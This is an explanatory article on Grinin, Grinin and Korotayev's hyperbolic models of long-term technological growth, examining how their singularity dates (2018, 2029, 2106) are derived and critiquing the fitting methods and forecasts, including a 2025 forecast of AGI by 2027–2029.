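# Anton Grinin, Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev on the technological singularity and slowing technological growth

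## Background: the authors, the singularity and hyperbolic growth

Anton Grinin, Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev are Russian researchers who study the pace of technological change over human history. They argue that this pace has risen for some 40,000 years along a simple mathematical curve, a hyperbola, and that it cannot follow the curve much longer because the curve would reach infinity at a definite date. That date is called the curve's "singularity", a word that the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made famous in a different sense. The three researchers expect slow progress until the 2030s, then a new acceleration, and a lasting slowdown around the start of the next century.

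Leonid Grinin, a philosopher of history and sociologist, devised the theory of technological stages behind the forecast. Andrey Korotayev, an anthropologist, had long worked on mathematical models of population and history, and Anton Grinin has written with Leonid Grinin on cyborgs and future technology. The three set out their calculation in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020), published in Technological Forecasting and Social Change, and in a book chapter, *Dynamics of Technological Growth Rate and the Forthcoming Singularity* (2020). The chapter dates the singularity to 2018 using past events alone, and to 2106 when they add events that their theory predicts. They published an expanded version, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (2022), and then a book of more than 600 pages, *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* (2024), which covers AI,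 medicine, robotics and the ageing of the world's population.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, including Korotayev and Leonid Grinin, start from that remark in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*.

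Kurzweil took up the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His singularity is a coming period, which he dates to 2045, when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life. He reasons that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so capability grows exponentially. Success then attracts more resources, and the growth rate itself rises. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity" and puts Kurzweil under "accelerating change". Nothing in Kurzweil's formula becomes infinite. In an exchange that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any growth fast enough to produce it.

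In mathematics, a function has a singularity where its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev use the word in this sense, though they do not believe that the pace of technology will ever be infinite. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, they treat the singularity date as a limit before which the growth curve must change course, and they take this change to be a slowdown. Panov and colleagues also call the point unattainable. Sandberg observes that physicists reason similarly about gravity, treating an infinite value in the equations as the point where the theory stops applying.

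### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. With hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose that two quantities both start at 1 and both need 40 years for their first doubling:

| Size | Year reached, exponential growth | Year reached, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
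| 4 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 120 | 70 |
| 16 | 160 | 75 |
| 32 | 200 | 77.5 |

The exponential quantity eventually passes any given size, but there is no year in which it becomes infinite. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 40 years, then 20, 10, 5 and so on. These times never add up to more than 80 years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 80.

The formula for hyperbolic growth is

y = C/(t* − t)

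where y is the size of the quantity at time t, C is a constant and t* is the singularity date. In the table C and t* both happen to be 80, so in year 60 the quantity is 80/20 = 4. An equivalent way to write the same curve is

dy/dt = y²/C

where dy/dt is the speed at which y is rising. Under exponential growth that speed is proportional to y, so a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast. Under hyperbolic growth it is proportional to the square of y, and a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast. In the work of the three authors y is itself a rate, the number of technological turning points per year, and dy/dt is therefore an acceleration: doubling the rate quadruples its acceleration. In percentage terms the growth at any moment is one divided by the years left, which comes to 2.5% a year with 40 years to go and 10% a year with ten.

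To check whether data follow such a curve, Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots the inverse, 1/y, against time. For a hyperbola, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. If the data depart from the hyperbola, the line bends.

A quantity growing hyperbolically must leave that curve before t*. It could then level off, shrink, or keep accelerating along an exponential, which is slower than the hyperbola near t* but still very fast by ordinary standards. Kurzweil's own curve never reaches infinity, so the existence of a singularity date does not count against it. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev therefore need a further argument to show that technology will slow down, and they look for one in the cycles of technological history and in the ageing of the population.

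### From a list of events to a singularity date

Because no statistics of invention go back 40,000 years, the authors start from a list of dated turning points, such as the beginning of farming, which they call phase transitions. They calculate the rate at each transition using a method from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which divides one by the number of years until the next transition. On Panov's own list, the first industrial revolution begins in 1500, the second in 1830 and the information revolution in 1950. The gaps are 330 and 120 years, so the rate rises from about 0.003 transitions a year to about 0.008. The method counts every transition equally, whatever its size, so a historian who splits one revolution into two stages of equal length doubles the measured rate for that period.

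Plain arithmetic, quite apart from the authors' own fitting, shows why such a list tends to give a hyperbola. Suppose that each gap is a fixed fraction r of the gap before it, with r between 0 and 1. An event at time t opens a gap of g years, and the following gaps last rg, r²g, r³g and so on. Added together, all the gaps still to come make a finite time:

t* − t = g + rg + r²g + … = g/(1 − r)

Panov's rate at time t is y = 1/g. Since g = (1 − r)(t* − t), it follows that

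y = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/(1 − r)

This is an exact hyperbola, and it holds at every event on the list. Take gaps of 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, so that r is one half:

| Year of event | Gap to next event | Rate per year | Years left until t* = 16 | Rate × years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.125 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows C, which equals 2 in every row, as the formula requires. If each gap were two thirds of the one before, C would be 3. Conversely, a fitted C implies that each gap has been, on average, about 1 − 1/C times the previous one.

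A close hyperbolic fit to a list of events therefore means that the gaps have shrunk by a roughly constant ratio. That may be an important fact about history, but the fit alone doesn't explain why the gaps shrank or give a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Real gaps shrink unevenly, so the authors have to look for the value of t* whose hyperbola passes closest to the points. They report a very close match, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be perfect).

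The last events in the list strongly affect the estimated singularity date, t*. When each gap is half the one before, the time from the last event to t* equals the last gap. In the example, the last gap runs from year 14 to year 15, so t* is year 16. Anyone who fills recent decades with closely spaced events will get a singularity date close to the present. Sandberg warns of this kind of bias, noting that we have more information about recent times, that recent events look more dramatic, and that it is easy to pick points that suit one's expectations, even without meaning to.

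### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity date came from demography. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between 1 and 1958 CE. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their constant C as 179 billion. Their t* was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with the exact day chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. They raised the time left until t* to the power 0.99 rather than 1, which makes little difference. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday to happen and was interested instead in how a society might control its own population.

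They had a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer made the idea more precise. More people means more inventors, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. If incomes stay at subsistence level, every improvement goes into feeding additional people. Together, these assumptions imply that population grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which is the hyperbolic equation. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev use this reasoning in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* to explain why their curve for technology looks so much like von Foerster's curve for population. What happened to the population curve is therefore relevant to the technology curve.

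In 1960, the population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implied doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives roughly 480 billion people for 1 July 2026. In World Population Prospects 2024, its latest edition, the UN Population Division projected 8.30 billion for that day, with growth of 0.83% over the year (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026).

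Writers give dates from 1970 to 2000 for when the population left the hyperbolic curve, largely because the growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before the total did. Growth peaked in 1963 at 2.28% a year, by the figures in Statistics Times' *World population*, when the formula predicted only about 1.6%. After that the predicted rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed around the middle of the 1970s. By 1990 the predicted rate was 2.7% and the actual rate about 1.8%. But the fast growth of the 1960s had put the total ahead of the forecast, and that lead took years to disappear. The total fell behind only after 1994, when it was still ahead according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

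This fits the three authors' reading of a singularity date better than a literal one. Someone who in 1960 took 2026 as the date by which acceleration had to end would have been right, but the forecast would not have been very useful, since growth began to slow in 1963, 63 years before that date. The same could be true of a singularity date for technology.

Newer data also cast doubt on how far back a single hyperbola fits. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* cites studies that trace the population pattern back many millennia, and in two cases a million years or more. Yakovenko, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, finds a good hyperbolic fit only from 1700 to 2000, with t* at 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a different and much slower curve, and Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. By this account, extrapolating the pre-1700 curve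 would have placed the singularity in 3130, and an unforeseen change in technology made it eleven centuries earlier.

Yakovenko also proposes replacing the hyperbola, which no longer fits, with a smooth curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then declines. The UN's figure for 2026 is already higher than that peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank totals, which are slightly lower. UN demographers expect the population to keep growing until the mid-2080s and peak at around 10.3 billion, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*.

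## Korotayev's re-analysis of Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for accelerating change is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which appears in several versions in *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point is a milestone in the history of life or technology, plotted by how long ago it happened (horizontal axis) and how many years passed before the next one (vertical axis). Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, finds that the points follow a hyperbola with a singularity date of 2029, and interprets that date as a sign of a slowdown.

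### From gaps to rates

Korotayev could not trace the data behind every version of the chart, so he chose the one that Kurzweil took from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Its 27 milestones begin with the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, and end with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995. Farming, the printing press and the steam engine come in between.

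Korotayev first turns each gap into a rate by Panov's method. Modis dates the Industrial Revolution to 1775 and modern physics, with radio and the car, to 1900. The gap is 125 years, so the rate in 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. Korotayev then tries different singularity dates, counts the years from each milestone to that date, and keeps the date that gives the smallest squared errors. The best curve is

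y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

with an R² of 0.9989. For 1775 it gives 0.008, the same as the list. Korotayev drops the exponent because it is so close to 1, and rounds the constant to 2. The curve then gives one milestone per century around 1829, 200 years before the singularity date, and one per thousand years around 29 CE.

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a reissue of the article, Korotayev (2025) also shows the best-fitting exponential curve for the same points, which has an R² of only 0.28. This poor fit rules out exponential growth at one steady rate over ten billion years, though Kurzweil himself theorizes that the growth rate rises. It has little bearing on whether computing power has grown exponentially over recent decades.

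### A second list with nearly the same curve

Panov compiled his list of "biospheric revolutions" in Moscow at about the time that Modis was working in Geneva, and neither knew of the other's work. Korotayev fitted the same type of curve to both:

| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago |
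| Last event | Internet and human genome, about 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 |
| Singularity date | 2029 | 2027 |
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |
| Each gap as a share of the one before (1 − 1/C) | 51% | 47% |

On both curves each gap is about half as long as the one before.

For Panov's list this is only approximate. Panov calculated that each phase was 2.67 times shorter than the last, so each gap is about 37% of the previous one. Most of the difference comes from the exponent. Raising the years left until the singularity to the power 1.01 instead of 1 hardly changes the rate for recent centuries, but lowers it by almost a fifth a billion years before the singularity. Panov's calculation also put the singularity in 2004, so the same 20 events can yield dates 23 years apart, depending on the method.

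### Korotayev's case for a slowdown

If history had stayed on the Modis–Kurzweil curve, changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would have come every five years by 2019 and would come every six months by 2028. Korotayev sees no reason to expect this, since no real rate can become infinite. He reads the singularity date as a sign of an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to deceleration.

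Korotayev's main evidence is population, which followed a hyperbola with a singularity date of 2027, almost the same as for the two lists, but left that curve decades before then. He puts the turning point in 1973 and thinks that technology also began to slow decades before its singularity date. He cites several studies in support, including Jonathan Huebner's 2005 paper on a possible decline in worldwide innovation and Robert Gordon's 2012 paper on whether US economic growth was over. He also cites David LePoire, who points to more expensive energy and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. LePoire adds that half of the discoveries are still to come at the inflection point of an S-shaped learning curve.

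These studies measure innovation, economic growth and energy costs, not phase transitions. Panov's method does use phase transitions, but it cannot detect a slowdown as it begins, because the rate at the latest transition is unknown until the next one arrives. His fitted curve puts the transition after 1991 in about 2011. Someone who counts the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would conclude that transitions are still on schedule, while someone who sees nothing of that rank since 1991 would conclude that the slowdown has begun.

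Korotayev's view also differs from the one he later took with the Grinins. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, the three treat the slower growth since the 1970s as a fluctuation and expect a new acceleration after the 2030s.

### Population and invention

The comparison with population carries weight only if something connects population to technology. Korotayev takes the connection from Kremer's loop, in which population and technology speed up each other's growth. It rests on the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many people there are. Korotayev (2022), in lecture slides, writes the effect of population on technology as

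dn/dt = kN

where n is the number of transitions so far, N is the population and k is a constant.

An appendix to the 2018 article reaches the same relation from another direction. Suppose that the population grows by the same factor α between one transition and the next. After n transitions it is proportional to αⁿ. If the population also follows a hyperbola, then

n = A − ln(t* − t)/ln α

where A is a constant, and the rate of transitions is

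dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(t* − t)

This is a hyperbola with the same singularity date as population. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev uses, found that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from each of Panov's transitions in human history to the next, and that the gaps between transitions shrank by about the same factor. With Panov's value of 2.67 for α, the constant 1/ln α is 1.02, well below the fitted 1.886. Fomin attributes the difference to Panov's method, which assigns each rate to the start of its gap. Using the middle instead brings the fitted constant close to 1.

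The loop broke when people in richer and better-educated societies began to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the population grow ever faster, so the number of potential inventors stopped growing hyperbolically.

That explains an end to hyperbolic acceleration, but not a slowdown since the 1970s. By Kremer's rule, the rate of invention depends on population size, and the population has roughly doubled since 1973, from about 4 billion to 8.3 billion. Technology should therefore be advancing about twice as fast as when population left its hyperbolic curve. The rate would begin to fall only when the population did, which UN demographers do not expect until the mid-2080s. An earlier slowdown needs some other cause, such as discoveries becoming harder to make or an older population inventing less.

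Kremer's loop also cannot account for the whole fit, because ten of Panov's 20 events happened at least 400,000 years ago and most of those involved no inventors. Korotayev points to earlier work in which he and others found hyperbolic growth in biological evolution too. Explaining the long curve therefore requires at least two mechanisms that happen to produce the same shape.

### How much a close fit proves

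Korotayev writes that he at first had serious doubts about both lists, and he still has many complaints about their dates and choice of events. He was persuaded by how well one simple formula fitted both. But a list of this kind will fit a hyperbola well even if its dates are random, as long as they get closer together towards the present.

If dates were scattered at random but evenly on a logarithmic scale, with one date on average each time the years left shrink by a factor of 2.7 (close to Panov's spacing), the gap after each date would be a random fraction of the time left, anywhere between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a fraction has a variance of 1. The time left in Panov's list runs from 4 billion years down to 77, and its logarithm has a variance of about 26. A hyperbola fitted to these random dates would therefore account for about 26/27 of the variation in the rates, an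 R² of 0.96.

Panov's R² of 0.9991 is well above that, and the gaps between his events typically differ from the curve by 15 to 20%. His events are spaced regularly on a logarithmic scale. History may have been that regular, or Panov may have looked for one or two great events in each era, using eras that get shorter towards the present, as they do in most textbooks.

Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, considers a version of this objection based on the Weber–Fechner law of perception, which holds that people judge differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. A recent century therefore seems longer than a remote one, and someone compiling a list of turning points is more likely to include recent events. Korotayev accepts that this bias can produce a hyperbolic pattern, but he attributes the pattern in these two lists mainly to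 a real acceleration.

His strongest support is that Modis and Panov worked separately. He finds no source in common between their bibliographies, and only one event, the origin of life, with about the same name and date in both. But he counts strictly. Many of the other entries describe the same developments under different headings:

| Development | Modis–Kurzweil list, years ago | Panov's list, years ago |
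|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the atmosphere | 2 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 550 million |
| Extinction of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | 66 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Burial of the dead | 105,700 | 125,000 |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 40,000 |
| Farming | 11,000 | 10,500 |
| Writing and early states | 4,907 | 5,500 |
| Age of the Buddha and classical Greece | 2,437 | 2,650 |
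| Fall of Rome | 1,440 | 1,485 |
| Printing | 539 | 500 |
| Steam-powered industry | 225 | 165 |

The figures for Panov are the midpoints of his ranges, counted back from 2000 for the historical period. Modis and Panov read different books, but the books describe the same history and divide it in much the same way. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one person's odd choices produced the curve, though a bias shared by historians and geologists still could have.

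The closeness of the two singularity dates is even weaker evidence. Both lists have an event in 1950 and another in the early or middle 1990s, and the last few events strongly affect the calculated date. Korotayev attributes much of the match to coincidence. He mentions other calculations that gave dates of 1981 for a different list of milestones and 2005 for world economic output. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated 1921 by one version of his method and 2025 by another.

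In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire cite a 2020 chapter by Modis for the view that there is no pattern at all.

Even if past growth was hyperbolic, technology need not slow down for good after leaving the curve. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, took the same calculations to mean that humanity would reach a crossroads with many possible paths around the middle of the century. Korotayev objects that the calculations do not give a mid-century date. Harper (2026) argues that growth changes its pattern as a singularity approaches, as population growth did, and that this rules out a blow-up. Such a change does rule out infinite growth, but growth could still be very fast.

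Economists can look for explosive growth more directly. Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics*, reasons that if it were near, some major economic statistics would already look unusual. He concludes that explosive growth, if it ever comes, will not come soon. This test needs no list of milestones, but like Panov's method, it may give little warning of a sudden change.

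### The 2025 article on human-level AI

In September 2025 Korotayev published a rather different account of the singularity date, *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, with Askar Akaev and Ilya Ilyin but without the Grinins, in the Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability close to one that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, will appear by 2027–2029. One reason they give is that these years coincide with the singularity dates of the two lists. They also cite forecasts by Kurzweil and by the heads of AI companies.

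Akaev and colleagues expect AGI to start a turning period of 15 to 20 years. It would end around 2045, Kurzweil's date for a superintelligence that can improve and reproduce itself without human help. They reject the idea that AGI could become such a superintelligence within weeks or months, because this would also require fully automated factories for chips, sensors and other parts, which they do not expect before the mid-2030s. They expect progress to continue if people keep control of AI and work in partnership with it, but expect decline if AI displaces people from work and social life.

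The long-run forecast is the same as in 2018. The three authors expect no acceleration of the kind Kurzweil predicts, and they think the pace of global evolution will slow after 2027–2029. But in 2018 Korotayev used that date to show that the old trend had to end, and warned against expecting anything dramatic when it arrived. In 2025 he and his co-authors treat it as evidence that a particular invention will arrive on time. His reissue of the 2018 article, also in 2025, keeps the original conclusion.

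The coincidence adds very little to the case for AGI by 2029, because both lists end in the 1990s and contain no information about recent AI. The article also repeats Korotayev's view that global development began to slow in the late twentieth century, around the same time as population growth. If so, development stopped following the hyperbola decades ago, and the curve gives no reason to single out 2027 or 2029. AGI may still arrive in those years, but the evidence for that has to come from AI itself.

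Another dataset in the article fits the hyperbola poorly. Akaev and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the rate of inventions and discoveries, using a database that runs to 2020, and obtain an R² of 0.95. The curve's midpoint is 1854, so by this measure the rate of invention was rising fastest in the mid-nineteenth century and has been levelling off since, whereas on the milestone lists it was still accelerating a century later. Like the milestone lists, these counts depend on what their compilers chose to include, but they support a slowdown more directly than the singularity date does.

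The article's population forecast raises another problem for the argument that falling birth rates will slow technology. Akaev and colleagues expect machines to take over more of the work of producing and using information, so that the world's population peaks at 8.73 billion in 2050 and falls to 7.9 billion by 2100. In Kremer's loop, fewer people would mean fewer inventions. But if machines do the inventing, falling birth rates no longer limit the pace of technology.

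## The Grinins' model of technological phases and the date 2106

The lists of Modis and Panov end in the 1990s and don't indicate what should come next. Since the mid-1990s, Leonid Grinin has had a theory that divides human history into great technological stages, each with the same sequence of phases. He uses the lengths of past phases to predict future ones, and these predictions move the three authors' singularity date from 2018 to 2106.

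### Four stages and six phases

Leonid Grinin calls each stage a production principle. The four production principles are hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, trade-industrial and scientific-cybernetic. Each of the last three began with a production revolution, which Grinin defines in *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History* (2007) as a change in the whole economy rather than in one industry. Such a revolution brings new and widely available resources into use and raises productivity, or the number of people the land can feed, by orders of magnitude.

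The Agrarian Revolution began the second stage, and the Industrial Revolution began the third. The Cybernetic Revolution began the fourth in the 1950s, with computers and automation. The Grinins and Korotayev expect this revolution to end in the 2060s or 2070s with the wide use of self-regulating systems. These are technical, biological or social systems, including AI, that operate and make decisions with little or no human intervention.

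Every stage goes through the same six phases, and the first three make up its revolution:

| Phase | Role | Example from the trade-industrial stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The revolution begins in a few places | 1430–1600: ocean navigation, water-powered machinery |
| 2 | The new methods spread and improve | 1600–1730: large-scale Dutch shipbuilding |
| 3 | The revolution reaches completion | 1730–1830: steam power, mechanised cotton mills |
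| 4 | Mature technology reaches most regions | 1830–1890: railways, coal, steel |
| 5 | The new system dominates the world | 1890–1929: electricity, cars, chemicals |
| 6 | New inventions prepare the next stage | 1929–1955: rockets, nuclear energy, the first computers |

According to *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, technological progress accelerates in phases 1 and 3, when breakthroughs come in bursts. It slows in phase 2, because people mostly improve and spread the technology they already have, and again in phase 6, when the old system runs into crises.

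The authors give the phases these lengths, in years:

| Stage | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 40,000 years ago | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Craft-agrarian | 10,000 years ago | 2,700 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 630 |
| Trade-industrial | 1430 | 170 | 130 | 100 | 60 | 39 | 26 |
| Scientific-cybernetic | 1955 | 40 | 35* | 25* | 15* | 10* | 10* |

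An asterisk (\*) marks a forecast. Phase 2 of the current stage began in 1995, with the spread of personal computers and mobile phones, but its end in 2030 is a prediction.

### The fits that give 2018 and 2106

The first calculation applies Panov's method to the 19 phases that have ended. The best curve is

V = 1.55/x^0.9

where V is the number of phase transitions per year and x is the number of years left until 2018. R² is 0.98. For 1830, with 188 years left, the curve gives a rate of 0.014, and the actual phase of 60 years gives 0.017. A regression on the logarithms of the figures in the table reproduces the equation.

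The authors then simplify the formula by treating the exponent 0.9 as 1. This matters more than they suggest because the series is long. For the earliest phase, the simplified formula gives less than 40% of the rate in their data.

For the second calculation they add four points, for the phases starting in 1995, 2030, 2055 and 2070. All four need a forecast, since even the phase that began in 1995 has not ended. The best curve becomes

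V = 3.32/x^0.98

with x now counting the years left until 2106, and R² is again 0.98. Here the exponent is close enough to 1 to ignore for recent centuries:

| Start of phase | Rate from phase length | 3.32/(2106 − year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1430 | 0.0059 | 0.0049 |
| 1830 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 1929 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 1955 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 1995 (forecast) | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 0.040 | 0.044 |
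| 2055 (forecast) | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| 2070 (forecast) | 0.100 | 0.092 |

The curve comes within 10% of all four forecasts, but it is off by more than 10% for every completed phase since 1430. For the phase that began in 1929, it gives only half the observed rate.

The authors prefer 2106 to 2018. They treat 2018 mainly as a check on their method, since it is close to 2027 and 2029, the dates from the other two lists. They think mathematics without a theory is not enough, and their theory predicts a new acceleration that the 2018 curve leaves out. They call the calculation with the forecasts "the main part of our paper".

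Their summaries are less consistent about the date. The abstract of *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* puts the singularity in the early 21st century, and the abstract of the expanded version puts it in the early 22nd. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2023), in *Долгосрочная динамика технологического роста* ("Long-term dynamics of technological growth"), again give the early 21st century in the summary, though they still treat 2106 as the main result. They also describe the singularity as an "attractor", a period around which to expect radical change, rather than an exact moment.

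### Slow, fast and slow again

The authors argue that technological progress has been slow since the 1990s and forecast that it will stay slow until the mid-2030s or early 2040s. It will then accelerate powerfully, probably starting in medicine and drawing in biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and computing. They expect another slowdown in the late 21st and early 22nd centuries, much more pronounced than that of recent decades.

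They argue that by around 2106 the present kind of technological progress will have begun to turn into another, accompanied by new social relations and a new pattern of consumption whose outlines are not yet clear. Their main reason for the later slowdown is the ageing of the world's population. In 2007 Leonid Grinin gave a different reason, that a society cannot for long change faster than its most conservative parts, such as religious beliefs and morals, which change only as one generation replaces another. The changes he expected between the 2040s and the 2090s would all fall within a single lifetime.

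Korotayev described the result differently during the coronavirus pandemic, in an interview with IQ.HSE, a site where HSE University in Moscow publishes commentary by its researchers. He said that a singularity had occurred in 2018 and that the world was now decelerating. He expected another wave of acceleration from 2030, with its own singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. But he saw no reason to think that this wave would be greater than the one of the 1950s and 1960s, and he thought that world economic growth had peaked in the mid-20th century.

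The phase lengths, however, imply a rate of 0.025 for 1955–1995, 0.040 from 2030 and 0.1 from 2070, which would make the coming wave up to four times as fast as the post-war one. Korotayev may have been thinking of economic growth and important inventions instead of phases, in which case the curve that gives 2106 does not measure what he was forecasting.

### How much of 2106 comes from history

The authors base their predicted phase lengths on what they call stable proportions. Phase 1, for example, takes up between 28% and 33% of every stage. They write that such consistency across all four stages "cannot be accidental". But most of the fourth stage has not happened yet, and they forecast its later phases from the proportions of the earlier stages, so the match between them is not evidence that the proportions are stable. Only the first three stages are evidence, and these agree less closely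 on some measures. Phase 3 was 15% longer than phase 4 in the craft-agrarian stage and 67% longer in the other two.

The proportions also have a simpler description. If each phase lasts 0.7 times as long as the one before, the six phases take up almost the same shares of a stage as they do in the authors' history:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share, three completed stages | 31% | 25% | 17% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
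| Share if each phase is 0.7 of the last | 34% | 24% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Current stage scaled from the averages, in years | 40 | 32 | 22 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Authors' forecast, in years | 40 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Gaps that shrink by a constant ratio produce a hyperbola, so the stable proportions and the hyperbolic fit are largely the same fact, and neither is independent evidence for the other.

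Because each phase is 0.7 times as long as the last, the forecast phase lengths also imply a singularity date close to 2106 without any fitting. The time from the start of a phase to the singularity is the phase's length divided by 0.3. The 35-year phase that began in 1995 gives 2112, the 25-year phase from 2030 gives 2113, the 15-year phase from 2055 gives 2105, and the 10-year phase from 2070 gives 2103.

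Those lengths depend heavily on the judgement that phase 1 of the Cybernetic Revolution lasted 40 years, ending in 1995. If it ended in 2005 instead, it lasted 50 years, and every later phase would be a quarter longer. With the average proportions of the completed stages, the singularity date would then move from about 2102 to about 2138. That shift of about 36 years is slightly more than Korotayev's margin of 20 to 30 years.

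The 19 completed phases, which cover 40,000 years, fit 2106 almost as well as 2018. When the curve is fitted to these phases alone, R² is 0.970 with the date fixed at 2106, compared with 0.976 for 2018. The exponent for 2106 is 1.00, which is closer to a true hyperbola than the authors' own result for 2018. The choice between the two dates therefore depends on the forecasts.

### What the rate measures

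The verbal forecast is also inconsistent with the phase lengths about the present. The authors write that progress accelerated in the first phase of the Cybernetic Revolution and has slowed since the 1990s. But their measure gives a higher rate of technological change for the current 35-year phase (0.029) than for the 40-year phase from 1955 to 1995 (0.025).

The rate has fallen short of the 2018 curve, which gives about 0.09 for 1995 and so implies a phase of 11 years and a new transition around 2006. A phase that lasts until 2030 is very slow by comparison. But the authors say that progress has also slowed compared with the first phase, and they support this with a count of inventions per decade from another source. The rate since 1995 almost exactly matches the 2106 curve, which they prefer.

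The theory and the data also conflict in other phases. Phase 6 is a time of crisis and slower progress in the theory, but it is the shortest phase of every completed stage in the data, and so the fastest. Progress is supposed to accelerate in phase 1, but the measured rate fell by almost half when farming began and by about a third at the start of the Cybernetic Revolution. Because phases never get longer within a stage, the measured rate can fall only from one stage to the next, so it cannot show the slow second phases that the theory describes.

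It doesn't show the later decline either. The predicted rate rises to 0.1 in 2070. The only sign of a slowdown in the numbers is that the final phase, from 2080 to 2090, is as long as the one before it rather than shorter, and the authors leave that phase out of the fit. The slow–fast–slow forecast comes from Grinin's account of what happens in each phase and from the argument about ageing, while the date 2106 comes from the phase lengths.

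Panov's method counts every transition equally, so a phase's rate depends only on its length. The century of steam power and mechanised cotton has a rate of 0.01 because Grinin makes it 100 years long, regardless of how much people produced. The measure is weaker still for the Stone Age, since six of the 19 observed phases follow the climate. Grinin explains that he linked the period's phases to major environmental changes because evidence about it is scarce. He linked phase 3 to the greatest spread of the glaciers, and phases 5 and 6 to the warming that followed. He argues that nature belongs among early people's means of production because they depended on it for almost everything. Even so, the lengths of these phases partly reflect the timing of an ice age.

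### The case for the model

The strongest point in the model's favour is that its phases were not invented to produce the date 2106. Leonid Grinin had already published them by 2007, with the next phase starting in the 2030s or 2040s and the whole stage ending around the turn of the 22nd century. He called the future lengths "highly hypothetical", a phrase he, Anton Grinin and Korotayev repeat in their later work. In his 2006 chapter *Periodization of History*, he warned that figures and coefficients "cannot prove too much by themselves", especially for ancient periods with unreliable dates.

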